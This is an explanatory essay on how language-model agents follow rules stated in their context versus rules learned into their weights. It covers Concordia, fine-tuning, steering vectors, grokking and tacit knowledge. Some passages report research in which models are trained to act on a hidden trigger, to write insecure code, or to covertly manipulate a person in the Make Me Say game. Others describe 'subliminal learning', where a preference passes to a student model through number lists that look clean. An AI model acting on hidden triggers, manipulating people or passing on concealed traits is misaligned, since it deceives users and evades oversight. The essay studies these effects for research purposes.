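# Implicit and explicit routines in language models: rules held in the weights and rules stated in words

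## What is the difference between an explicit and an implicit routine?

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues whatever text it receives. Developers build agents on such models by giving the model a description of a situation and treating its continuation as an action. These agents often behave regularly enough that an observer could say they follow rules. For example, an agent may refuse every request for a certain kind of joke, or address strangers formally and friends casually. The rule may be written in the text from which the model produces the action. If it is not, the regularity comes from the neural network itself, as a result of its training.

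Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) described both kinds of routine in a short passage on simulated people in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*. An explicit routine, in their terms, is a rule that an agent keeps and uses as text. They wrote that other routines exist implicitly in the network and "may not be precisely articulable in natural language". This combines a claim about where a rule is stored with a claim about whether anyone can put it into words. The two claims need separate evidence, for reasons that depend on how such an agent produces an action.

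### Context and weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the sequence, and the process repeats.

The probabilities depend on the context and the weights. The context is the text the model has been given or has written so far. The weights are the numbers in the neural network, and large models have many billions of them. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same while people use the model. The probability of x given c is usually written p(x | c), where x is the next piece of text and c is the context. This notation leaves out the weights, which is a little misleading because they determine the function p. A model asked for the capital of France will answer "Paris" even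 if nothing in the context supplies the name. If a sentence in the context says that the government has moved to Lyon in a certain novel, the model's answer to a question about the novel changes, though its weights stay the same.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a chosen set of examples. It adjusts the weights to make the text of the examples more probable. This produces a different function p, which may respond differently to the same context c. Adding text to c and altering p are therefore two ways to change how an agent behaves.

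### How a Concordia agent chooses an action

The 2023 paper introduced Concordia, a software library that researchers use to build simulations, such as an election in a small town, in which each person is an agent running on a language model. Another program, called the Game Master after the narrator in tabletop role-playing games, determines the result of each attempted action and sends the agents descriptions of what they perceive. Both the observations and the actions are English text.

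The agent has a long-term memory, m, which is a set of strings recording everything it has experienced. Because m soon grows too long to fit into a context, the agent also has a working memory, z, made up of the current states of several components. Each component is a small module that tracks one aspect of the agent's situation, and its state is a plain-language statement such as "Alice is at work". The designer chooses the components, so one may track a plan and another the agent's finances. To update its state, a component retrieves relevant strings from m and uses the language model to summarise them or reason from them.

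Then comes the action. In slightly simplified notation, the paper's formula is

a ~ p(· | f(z))

Here a is the action, a sentence such as "Alex makes breakfast", and ~ means "is sampled from". The language model is p, and the dot stands for all the continuations it might give, each with its probability. The bar again means "given". The function f formats the component statements in z as one piece of text, in the simplest case by joining them. The program gives this text to the model as context, and the model's continuation becomes the action.

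The formula does not include m. Long-term memory affects an action only through the components, so a rule in m has no effect at a given moment unless a component has brought it into z. Much therefore depends on retrieval, for which Concordia borrows the design of *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), a simulation of a town with 25 characters. The program gives every memory three scores. Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for each hour of game time since the agent last retrieved the memory. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the memory is created. Relevance measures how close the memory's text is in meaning to the present situation. The program rescales the scores to a common range, adds them up, and puts as many of the top-ranked memories into the context as will fit. A rule stored as a memory keeps about 43 per cent of its raw recency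 score after a week of game time without being retrieved, and less than 3 per cent after thirty days. Failure to retrieve a relevant memory was among the most common errors that Park and colleagues observed.

The library has since changed, but the point still holds. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a redesign in which any number of context components feed a single acting component, which returns one action per step.

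### The passage on routines

Vezhnevets and colleagues (2023) suppose that people keep routines in long-term memory and recall them when needed, since reciting a routine all day would leave little room in working memory for anything else. Because these routines are stored as language, they are somewhat fragile. They can be hard to recall, and people often forget the ones they do not use, but they can also write them down and keep them permanently. A Concordia agent "forgets" a routine only in a mild sense, because the string is still in m but ranks too low to reach the context.

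An agent can also behave as if it were following an explicit routine when its context doesn't state that routine. They say this happens when the routine exists in the weights. As an example, they note that people can avoid obscenity without being able to define it. They propose fine-tuning to give an agent such a routine.

The passage gives no further detail and reports no experiment. Its wording is also more cautious than later uses of the idea. Implicit routines "may not" be precisely articulable, which leaves open that many of them are.

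Explicit routines have become a common engineering technique. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) covers agents that store procedures, called "skills", outside the weights and retrieve the right one when a familiar problem comes up. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) gives a practical reason for this, arguing that agents working on long tasks benefit from having some procedures in a form that people can inspect and modify. When fine-tuning puts a procedure into the weights, nobody can read it there or replace a single step.

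### Alice and the plate

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) illustrate this division of labour in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, which uses a model of much the same design, but as a theory of how people behave. In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana on the table. Retrieval adds two memories, that she is hungry and that she likes to eat apples. The context ends with the question of what Alice does next, and the likely continuation is that she eats the apple.

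Now suppose her memory also holds the sentence "It is forbidden to eat apples". With that sentence in the context, eating the apple becomes a less likely continuation. A memory that her friend Bob asked her a few minutes ago to save the apple for him would also make eating it less likely, and she would probably choose the banana. In the paper's account, the prohibition would probably have a stronger effect than the request. It would also be recalled on many other occasions involving apples, whereas Bob's request matters only here.

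Then they replace the banana with a plate. Alice does not eat the plate, and she needs no memory stating that plates are inedible, because that knowledge is already in the weights. Eating it would be a likely continuation only if the text included a sentence such as "this plate is edible".

This is a thought experiment, and the paper presents its outcomes as likely without reporting a run. It still illustrates how every explicit routine depends on the weights. The prohibition works only because the network has learned how "forbidden" affects the sentences that follow it. But deleting the sentence that states an explicit routine removes its effect, whereas Alice's restraint towards plates can't be removed this way because no sentence states it.

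The model can also generate some of the text in its context. In the same example, the agent may first generate the question of how long it is until Alice's next meal. If the model's answer is that she has a feast in an hour, that answer is added to the context and makes it more likely that she eats nothing. The answer puts knowledge from the weights into words, and it then affects later output as any other written statement in the context would.

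### Explicit and implicit norms

Leibo and colleagues extend the distinction from the routines of one agent to the norms of a society. In their theory, a norm is behaviour that a large community, made up mostly of strangers, conventionally encourages by showing approval or by disapproving of the alternative. Explicit norms are those that people can articulate as rules in standard language, such as laws and proverbs. Implicit norms "cannot be precisely articulated as a single standard in natural language". People learn them from examples and mostly agree on what violates them, but cannot produce a consistent underlying rule. The standard example is how close to stand to someone in conversation.

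Besides defining the two kinds of norm by whether they can be stated in words, they draw a second distinction. Explicit norms, at least when new, are stored in memory and take effect when retrieved into the context, while implicit norms are stored in the weights.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and longer version of the theory, explains more clearly what "precisely articulated" means. A norm is explicit if a community has standardised wording that its members all use to decide what conforms to the norm and what violates it. The norm for conversational distance is implicit because people express it differently: one person says a third of a metre, another gives a different figure, and a third shows it with a gesture. Tipping is also implicit, since the right amount varies with the restaurant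 and the service in ways that nobody has laid down. A law is explicit even if it is ambiguous, because everyone can cite the same text.

This is a reasonable way to sort a community's norms, but it depends on whether members share a wording, and shared wording need not be informative. "Better late than never" counts as explicit on this account, though it would not help a stranger predict which latecomers a host will forgive. The paper acknowledges this problem as the "poverty of proverbs", because a saying short enough to spread by word of mouth holds too little information for complicated situations. Conversely, a researcher might measure how far apart people in a community stand when they talk, and describe the pattern very well in words that none of them use.

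### Four questions in one word

So "implicit" has by now come to cover answers to several questions that are worth keeping apart:

1. Where does the rule sit, in text that enters the context or in the weights?
2. Can the agent report the rule when asked?
3. Can anyone, whether the agent or an observer, state the rule exactly?
4. Is there one rule at all, or a large number of separate habits that happen to look regular from outside?

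Location is the easiest of these to test, at least in principle. In the 2024 version, Leibo and colleagues describe a "virtual lesion", in which one deletes a particular memory and observes what the agent does next. If the behaviour stops, the rule was acting from memory, and if it continues, the rule is in the weights. Some writers on agents use "implicit" and "explicit" to refer only to location. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), for example, calls an agent's know-how implicit when it is in the language model's weights and explicit when it is in the agent's program code.

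An agent may be unable to report a rule that somebody else could work out from its behaviour or its probabilities. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) defines a model's implicit knowledge as everything that an algorithm with a fixed computing budget could extract from the model's probabilities, which can be much more than the model states when asked. The theory of norms supports its claim that implicit norms are hard to put into words with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's studies of "moral dumbfounding", in which people firmly condemn an act such as eating one's own dead dog but cannot give a reason that survives questioning. Those studies show that the people themselves could not state their rule, but they do not show whether a patient observer could have written it down.

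The hardest of the four questions is whether there is a single rule to find. Philosophers have long asked this about neural networks, and *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises the current dispute. Céline Budding argued in 2025 that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it, although Davies himself denied that neural networks have it. One of his conditions is causal systematicity, which requires, roughly, that the same inner state produce the answer in every case the rule covers. A network that met this condition would have an inner state corresponding to the rule. A network that failed it might give the same answers through many unrelated associations, and a sentence describing its behaviour would then be only a summary.

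Whether a rule is held in the weights and whether it can be stated precisely are different tests of implicitness, and they can conflict within the theory of norms itself. Take modus ponens, the inference from "if it's raining, then the ground is wet" and "it's raining" to "the ground is wet". Textbooks state the rule in a line, yet Leibo and colleagues hold that with enough practice the pattern passes into the weights and becomes an implicit norm. The practised rule is then implicit by location, even though it is still as explicit as a rule can be by statability. Elsewhere in the same paper they write, more carefully, that a practised explicit norm ends up "functioning like an implicit norm", which describes how the norm works without implying that it can no longer be stated.

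A defender of the definition could reply that the rule in the weights may no longer be quite the textbook rule, and may itself have become hard to state. The 2024 version describes what ends up in the network as a compressed version of the stated norm, and the 2026 paper allows that trained reasoners skip steps and substitute hunches. The reply could be right in some cases, but it is a conjecture about how rules change as they are learned, so it has to be checked against behaviour rather than settled by definition. It also doesn't explain another of the authors' examples, a road with a posted limit of 65 miles per hour where everyone is expected to drive at 75. They call the expectation an implicit norm, although "Drive at 75 here" states it about as exactly as the sign states the law.

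Conversely, a pattern can come from the context even though nobody has stated it. Through in-context learning, a language model can extend the pattern in a handful of worked examples in its context to a new case, without any change to its weights. For example, an agent whose memory supplied ten restaurant bills, with the tip left on each, might tip acceptably on the eleventh even though no sentence in that text stated the pattern.

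It seems best to define an implicit routine only by its location, as a regular way of behaving that comes from the weights and is not stated in the context. Whether the model can report a given implicit routine, whether the routine can be put into words, and whether it is a single rule at all must be checked case by case.

### When a statement counts as exact

To find out whether a routine is "precisely articulable", we need a standard for success, which the phrase itself does not supply. One workable standard is that a wording states a routine exactly if a reader with nothing else to go on can use it to sort new cases as the agent does. To apply this test, we collect cases the agent has not yet judged, get its verdicts, give the wording and the cases to the reader, and count how often the reader's verdicts match the agent's. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026)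 uses a related procedure, comparing models limited to stated criteria with models free of that limit.

The cases have to be new because otherwise a list of old verdicts would count as a statement of the routine. It is just as important that the reader doesn't already have the routine. "Leave an appropriate tip" works for someone who grew up with tipping, but only because they already have the habit the sentence was supposed to convey. Every reader needs some prior knowledge, if only of the language. The problem is especially serious when the reader is another language model, because its training text may have given it much the same habits as the agent. One control is to have the reader sort the cases without the statement first, then credit the statement only with the improvement.

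Agreement between a reader's predictions and an agent's verdicts is a matter of degree, and it cannot be expected to reach 100 per cent when the agent's actions are sampled. If an agent refuses a certain borderline request nine times in ten, a reader who always predicts refusal will be right nine times in ten on average, and no rewording that predicts a single verdict for that request can do better. A shortfall is evidence of something unstated only if sampling does not account for it. Even a perfect score does not show how the agent reaches its verdicts. "Drive at 75 here" would predict the traffic equally well whether each driver was following a rule about speed or keeping up with the car in front.

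## How can weights carry out a rule that no text in the context states?

Suppose an agent has to choose between 50 pounds for certain and a coin toss that pays 120 pounds on heads and nothing on tails. Its context describes the two options, labels them A and B, and asks for a letter, but doesn't mention risk or say how to choose. The agent picks the coin toss 27 per cent of the time. Its developers then fine-tune it on several thousand other choices in which the recorded answer is always the riskier option. After this training, the agent picks the coin toss 88 per cent of the time when given the same text.

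The numbers are invented, but researchers have run very similar experiments. The context c is the same before and after, so the change in p(x | c) must come from the weights, and the agent now has an implicit routine.

### From examples to regular behaviour

The change is easier to follow in log-odds, which are close to what the network computes. An option with probability p has log-odds of ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50 per cent and negative below it. A probability of 27 per cent corresponds to log-odds of −1, and 88 per cent to +2. The network's last step gives every token a score, the logit, and the difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If A and B are the only answers with any real chance, the log-odds of B are B's logit minus A's. In the invented case, fine-tuning has raised that difference by 3, which multiplies the odds of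 the coin toss by about 20.

Training produces such a shift in many small steps. For each example, the training program computes −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the recorded answer. It calculates how a small increase in each weight would change this quantity, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The push on the log-odds equals 1 − p, so it falls from 0.73 when the model gives the risky option 27 per cent to 0.12 when it gives 88 per cent. The program never forms or stores a sentence such as "take the riskier option".

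The behaviour becomes regular because the same weights process every input. Suppose a model is trained to choose the riskier of two options in scenarios about jobs, bets and medical treatments, and the riskier option is labelled A as often as B. Changes to the weights that favour one letter help with some examples and hurt with others, so they roughly cancel out, while changes that favour the riskier option accumulate. Training can also make the model memorise individual answers, and how much it does so depends on the data and the training settings.

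Even a uniform shift would differ from the rule "always take the risk". If fine-tuning added 3 to the log-odds of taking the risk in every scenario, a ruinous gamble that started at −5 would end at −2, and the agent would still decline it about seven times in eight. A mild gamble that started at +1 would end at +4, and the agent would accept it about 98 per cent of the time. An observer who tested only mild gambles would write down a rule that fails for ruinous ones.

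### Adapters and steering vectors

As a network processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The activations differ from text to text, while the weights stay fixed. Each list can be treated as a vector, which has a direction and a length in a space of thousands of dimensions. Much of a layer's computation consists of multiplying an incoming vector x by a weight matrix W.

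Full fine-tuning adjusts W itself. An adapter leaves W alone and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is a d by r matrix and A is an r by k matrix. The developer chooses r, the rank, and usually makes it small. The usual method of this kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row aᵀ, and the layer's output becomes

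W′x = Wx + b(aᵀx)

Here aᵀx is a single number, the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and it measures how well the input matches a. The adapter multiplies the direction b by this number and adds the result to the output. With a = (0.5, 0.25) and b = (3, −1), the input (1, 2) gives a match of 1, so the adapter adds (3, −1). The input (2, −4) gives a match of 0, so it adds nothing. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 numbers to train, whereas W has 16.8 million.

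A steering vector is even simpler, just a fixed list of numbers that a program adds to the activations at some layer, whatever the input. If the match aᵀx is about the same for every input, a rank-1 adapter acts like a steering vector. This is roughly what happens in several fine-tuned models.

### When the change is a single direction

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to the invented one. In out-of-context reasoning, a fine-tuned model acts on what its training examples jointly imply, in situations unlike any of them. The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model, to always pick either the risky option or the safe one, without telling it which was which. They then tested whether the model would identify itself as risky or safe. An adapter in one layer, around layer 22, did as well as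 adapters in every layer.

They then looked at what this adapter added to the activations. They recorded the added vector at 20 tokens of a training example about a gamble and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson's naval campaign before Trafalgar. They compared the vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Nearly every pair had an absolute value close to 1, so the added vectors lay along nearly the same line in both texts, although absolute values don't show how long each vector was or which way it pointed along that line. A steering vector trained from scratch matched or beat the adapter on this test, and on two others in which the model had to work out which city or mathematical function a codename stood for.

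Adding the same vector to a model's activations every time can produce a choice that depends on the options. The vector can't simply make the letter B more likely, because that would fail whenever A was the risky choice. Wang and colleagues offer what they call a fuzzy hypothesis that the base model already represents risk and uses that representation in many computations, and that training finds a vector that moves activations towards it. The later layers, which can already compare options, then make the choice. Some of their evidence fits this well. When they compared the direction learned in safety training with the model's output vocabulary, the ten closest tokens included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages, though also "clarinet". But the direction for a codename that stood for Tokyo matched nothing recognisable.

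Adding a fixed vector to a model's computation can produce behaviour that depends on the context. In one task, researchers wanted a model to take risks only when a certain trigger appeared in the context, and play safe otherwise. They added the same vector at the last token every time, and the model behaved correctly on almost all new examples of the kind used in training. They tentatively explain this through attention, the mechanism by which the computation at one token draws on earlier tokens. The vector seems to change what the last token draws from the rest of the text, so that it picks up the trigger when there is one. When the researchers restored that part of attention to its original state throughout the network, the effect disappeared.

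Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, used rank-1 LoRA adapters to train Gemma 2 9B to take gambles, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B to write code with security holes, and Gemma 2 27B to play Make Me Say. In that game, the model tries to get the other person to say a target word, here "ring" or "spring", without using the word or revealing the aim. The researchers then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and counted the answers that correctly described the trained behaviour.

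| Addition to the model | Gambles | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter, best single layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Steering vector extracted from the adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Steering vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The rank-1 adapter does as well as the much larger one except in the word game, and a single vector recovers nearly all of its effect. But the paper's claim that the vector recovers the behaviour rests on scores that measure the model's self-descriptions, not how many gambles the steered model accepted. A vector that only made risk-related words more likely would also do well on a question that asks the model to choose between "risk" and "safety". Bozoukov and colleagues also found no common direction for self-description. When they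 trained separate copies of the same model, one on gambles and one on insecure code, the directions were nearly unrelated, and using one task's vector on the other gave scores between 0.10 and 0.22.

Similar results exist for abilities that look much harder to compress, such as reasoning. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that training one vector at one layer, with everything else frozen, often recovered a substantial part of the gain that full fine-tuning with reinforcement learning brings on six benchmarks.

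The vector's few thousand numbers hold only part of the rule, because the vector works only in a network that already has the machinery it acts on. The same was true of the ban on apples in Alice's memory. Different vectors can also serve the same rule. When Wang and colleagues retrained the vector for the same mathematical function from different random starting points, the resulting vectors had low similarity to one another.

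### A learned procedure for addition

Sometimes training also has to build the mechanism that carries out the rule. In a classic example, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to add two numbers modulo a fixed p. This is clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. The training data contained sums and their answers but no statement of a method. The researchers worked out the method the networks had learned by examining their weights and activations.

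For each input a, the network computes a rotation by the angle wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/p. It combines the rotations for a and b using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

According to the companion web page *grokking paper*, the last step scores each possible answer c based on cos(w(a + b − c)). The cosine is at its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens when c is the right answer.

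With a single rotation speed, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. For p = 31 and w = 2π/31, it scores 1 and they score 0.98. If the network also uses a rotation five times as fast, the right answer totals 2 and the best wrong answer 1.51. The networks that Nanda and colleagues examined used between three and eight speeds, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). To check their account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation one speed at a time and observed the effect.

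These networks became known for "grokking", in which they memorised their training sums early but began to get new sums right only long afterwards. Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation procedure grew gradually during this delay, and that the network later lost its memorised answers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes part of that last stage to weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks weights and so removes the frequencies the procedure does not need.

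Other networks add correctly by other methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes the rotation method, by then known as the "clock" algorithm, and an alternative called "pizza" that Zhong and colleagues found in 2023. A single network can also run several algorithms at once. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) fitted the formula for each algorithm to artificial data generated from the other, and each fit explained 81 per cent of the variance. A good fit to the clock formula is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the clock. A better test holds the difference between the two inputs fixed and measures how much the score of the right answer still varies, as a share of its total variation. Zhong and colleagues got 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network; the networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* all scored above 0.97.

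### A preference passed on through numbers

In the experiments described so far, the training examples displayed the behaviour, even if they never named it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can sometimes learn a behaviour from examples that don't display it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

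One copy of a model, the teacher, receives a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of its context, which says that the model loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The researchers ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and they discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a second copy, the student, on the remaining lists, 10,000 in this case, without the cat prompt. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

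The teacher's preference is an explicit routine because a sentence in its context states it. The student learns the same preference as an implicit routine from 10,000 lists in which a reader would find no rule. Neither the lists nor the student's context mentions an animal.

The effect can be large, but it is erratic. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 2.5 7B mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After fine-tuning on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4 per cent with an adapter of rank 32, 20.8 per cent at rank 8 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. Nief and colleagues found no effect for dolphins at any rank.

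Lists of numbers can pass a liking for cats from a teacher model to a student trained on them. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trace this effect mainly to a steering vector. They computed a teacher vector by averaging the difference that the cat prompt makes to the model's activations. Fine-tuning on the numbers shifted the student's activations in much the same direction. When they removed the teacher vector while the teacher was generating its lists, students trained on those lists acquired almost none of the preference. Adding the vector without the cat prompt produced lists that passed on the preference. In the trained student, resetting activations along the learned direction to their original values removed more than half of the effect, so one vector explains much of the transfer but not all of it.

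On this account, the vector makes the model speak warmly of cats and also changes its choice of numbers in meaningless ways that depend on how that particular network is arranged. Filtering removes only the first effect. A student with the same arrangement can reproduce the number choices by acquiring the vector, and the liking for cats comes with it. If this is right, a preference should pass to the student only if the teacher's vector can induce it directly. Across 16 animals, Blank and colleagues found that preferences tended to transfer more strongly when steering with the vector had a stronger effect (a rank correlation of about 0.75). For the four animals where steering had no effect, the preference did not transfer at all.

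The same account explains why Cloud and colleagues found transfer only when teacher and student shared a base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small Pythia models that differ in controlled ways, and found that some transfer can occur without a shared base model, but little. A student counted as affected if it gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 per cent of students were affected, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in their starting weights and in the order of their training data, 19 per cent were affected, and the median gain among those was 0.8 points. The gap disappeared when students learned directly from the teacher's probabilities over possible next tokens, but transfer is much less surprising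 in that case because those probabilities include the ones for animal names.

Tang and colleagues also give reason to doubt that the signal must lie in subtle patterns within each list. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only each number's frequency. This preserved between 40 and 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia models, and between 5 and 36 per cent in OLMo, another family of models. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling numbers across a larger model's lists sharply reduced transfer, so what carries the signal probably differs from model to model.

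Researchers disagree about how widely the effect occurs in practice. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of adapters because it vanished in their tests when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues found the same in three models. Tang and colleagues did obtain the effect with full fine-tuning, but in a model of only 160 million parameters. The effect also tends to require a lot of data. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that most demonstrations use tens of thousands of examples.

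*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* describes a Qwen student trained on the wolf data under a system prompt saying that it was ChatGPT. With a rank-8 adapter, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of answers under that prompt and in 0.9 per cent under Qwen's usual one. The sentence "You are ChatGPT, created by OpenAI" does not mention wolves, yet replacing it nearly abolishes the behaviour. Someone using the "virtual lesion" test, which involves deleting a piece of text and seeing whether the behaviour stops, would wrongly conclude that the sentence contains the rule. The test shows that the behaviour depends on the text, but one also has to check that the text states the rule, for example by giving the same sentence to the model before fine-tuning.

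### When "rule" is the right word

All these networks behave regularly, but regular behaviour does not by itself show that they follow rules. The philosopher W. V. Quine made this point in 1970 against Noam Chomsky's proposal that speakers of a language know grammatical rules they cannot state. A rule fits behaviour if it describes the behaviour correctly, and it guides behaviour if it helps to produce it. Many different sets of rules can fit the same behaviour. Quine asked what could make one of these sets the one that guides a speaker who cannot say which rules they are using.

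More observations can distinguish two rules only if the rules sometimes give different answers. The coin-toss agent's choices fit "take the riskier option", but they may equally fit "take the option with the biggest possible prize". A choice between 100 pounds for certain and a coin toss for 90 pounds would distinguish these rules. No such test can distinguish a clock network, a pizza network and a complete table of memorised sums if all three always give the right answer.

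Martin Davies proposed a way to answer Quine by looking at what happens between input and output. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains his account with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". Davies sets three conditions for saying that such a network has tacit knowledge of a rule:

- **Semantic description.** Its inputs and outputs must be about something. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "Paris" clearly are.
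- **Causal systematicity.** Where several inputs and outputs share a pattern, one mechanism inside the network must produce them all. In Davies's words, it "operates as a causal common factor to mediate those several transitions".
- **Syntactic structure.** Inputs with the same meaning must share some physical property, such as a pattern of activation, that causes the network to send them through the common mechanism.

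An intervention can show whether a network meets the second condition. Changing a common mechanism changes the answers to every question about the tower, whereas changing one entry in a network that memorised each sentence separately affects only that sentence.

Davies thought that the kind of neural network he discussed in 1990 fails the third condition. Such a network represents a word as a pattern spread over many units, and the pattern shifts with the surrounding words. For example, "coffee" produces somewhat different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If nothing is exactly the same in every input about coffee, nothing guarantees that these inputs engage the same mechanism, so the network also lacks causal systematicity.

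Budding replies that the third condition is too strict. Language models represent words and phrases that have similar meanings with similar activations, and this similarity may be enough for them to share processing. As evidence she cites Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited a small part of one layer in the model GPT-J so that its answers put the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change carried over to paraphrases not used in making the edit and mostly left unrelated facts alone, which is roughly what one would expect if a common mechanism produced the answers.

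Budding calls this evidence preliminary, with good reason. The edits sometimes failed to spread to paraphrases and sometimes damaged other facts. Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so a successful edit does not show that the fact was stored at the edited place. A defender of Davies might add that Budding uses the spread of edits to support both the second and third conditions, although the third was supposed to explain why the second holds. I think this objection weakens her argument less than it seems to.

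If interventions show that one mechanism produces the whole family of answers, the inputs must have enough in common to activate it, even if no one can say what that is.

The modular-addition networks are a clearer case. Removing one rotation speed affects sums throughout the table, so the procedure contributes to all of them and can reasonably be said to guide the network's answers. During the earlier memorising phase, the network's answers merely fitted the rule of addition on the sums it had seen.

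The risk-taking model is harder to classify. Its learned vector is a common factor behind many choices, since removing it should undo them together. But Wang and colleagues found that a constant vector did as well as the adapter on their test. A constant vector is the same whatever the options are, so it cannot identify the risky one. The network must already have had a way to do that before fine-tuning. "Take the riskier option" describes the combined effect of the vector and that earlier ability, while "lean towards risk" is probably a better description of what training added. The two descriptions imply different behaviour outside the training scenarios, for instance in how the model talks about danger when it has no choice to make.

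A rule can meet Davies's conditions and still be possible to state. Budding distinguishes a rule that is tacit because an observer needs special tools to find it from one whose mechanism has no meaningful description even in principle. She adds that whether a rule is of the second kind depends partly on the observer's vocabulary. For example, earlier analyses of networks that perform modular multiplication found a dense mixture of frequencies with no evident order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the use of a mathematical transform suited to addition. Under the transform suited to multiplication, the pattern is sparse and shows that the network converts products into sums. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5. This procedure takes a few lines to write down, but the earlier analyses missed it because they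 described the network in the wrong terms.

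## Why might a routine resist exact statement?

Vezhnevets and colleagues suggested in 2023 that some routines may not be precisely articulable. They gave the example that people can avoid obscenity without being able to define it, but they did not explain what makes a routine hard to articulate. Philosophers, lawyers and sociologists have offered several explanations. A rule may have blurred edges, or it may be exact but enormously long. The language may lack a word for it. Readers may need a skill that words can't give them, or the knowledge may belong to a group rather than to any one member. Some of these explanations apply to people but not to neural networks, and most of them still leave some way to state the rule.

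### Concepts with no common feature

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common. Many have winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball against a wall isn't trying to win. Many need skill, but some depend on luck. He compared games to a family in which some members share a nose and others a way of walking, but no single feature appears in all of them. If he was right, nobody can define "game" by listing features that all games have and nothing else has, though other forms of definition may still be possible.

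Wittgenstein also held that such a concept has no fixed boundary unless someone draws one for a particular purpose. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point about laws in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes a child's electric toy car. Hart called this open texture. Lawmakers can't foresee every case, and they haven't decided what they want in those they didn't foresee. When a child brings a toy car to the park, an official has to weigh the children's fun against the quiet of the park.

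The rule resists exact statement because it is unfinished. Until the official decides whether it covers toy cars, there is no right answer for a wording to capture, so an accurate description would leave that question open.

A language model's weights, by contrast, already determine the probability of each answer to any complete text that describes the toy car and asks for a yes or a no, even if no developer ever thought about toy cars. The probabilities may shift when somebody rewords the question, and the boundary may be strange, but nobody has to decide where it lies. Open texture is therefore a problem for rules written in a model's context, such as "no vehicles in the park", but it gives much less reason to think that a routine in the weights has no exact statement.

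### Obscenity in the US Supreme Court

In *Roth v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court held that the constitutional protection of free speech does not cover obscene material, which it described as dealing with sex in a way that appeals to "prurient interest", roughly a shameful or morbid interest. In 1964 the Court considered whether Ohio could punish Nico Jacobellis for showing Louis Malle's film *Les Amants*, and it ruled that the film was not obscene. Justice Potter Stewart agreed in a short opinion, which UMKC School of Law's *Regulation of Obscenity* reprints. He thought that only hard-core pornography could be banned. He wrote "I know it when I see it", but he declined to define it and doubted that he could.

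Stewart's remark could be true whether he applied a stable standard that he couldn't describe or reacted to each film without following any standard. His confidence is consistent with both possibilities, but a record of his verdicts on many films might distinguish them, especially if he judged some of the films twice.

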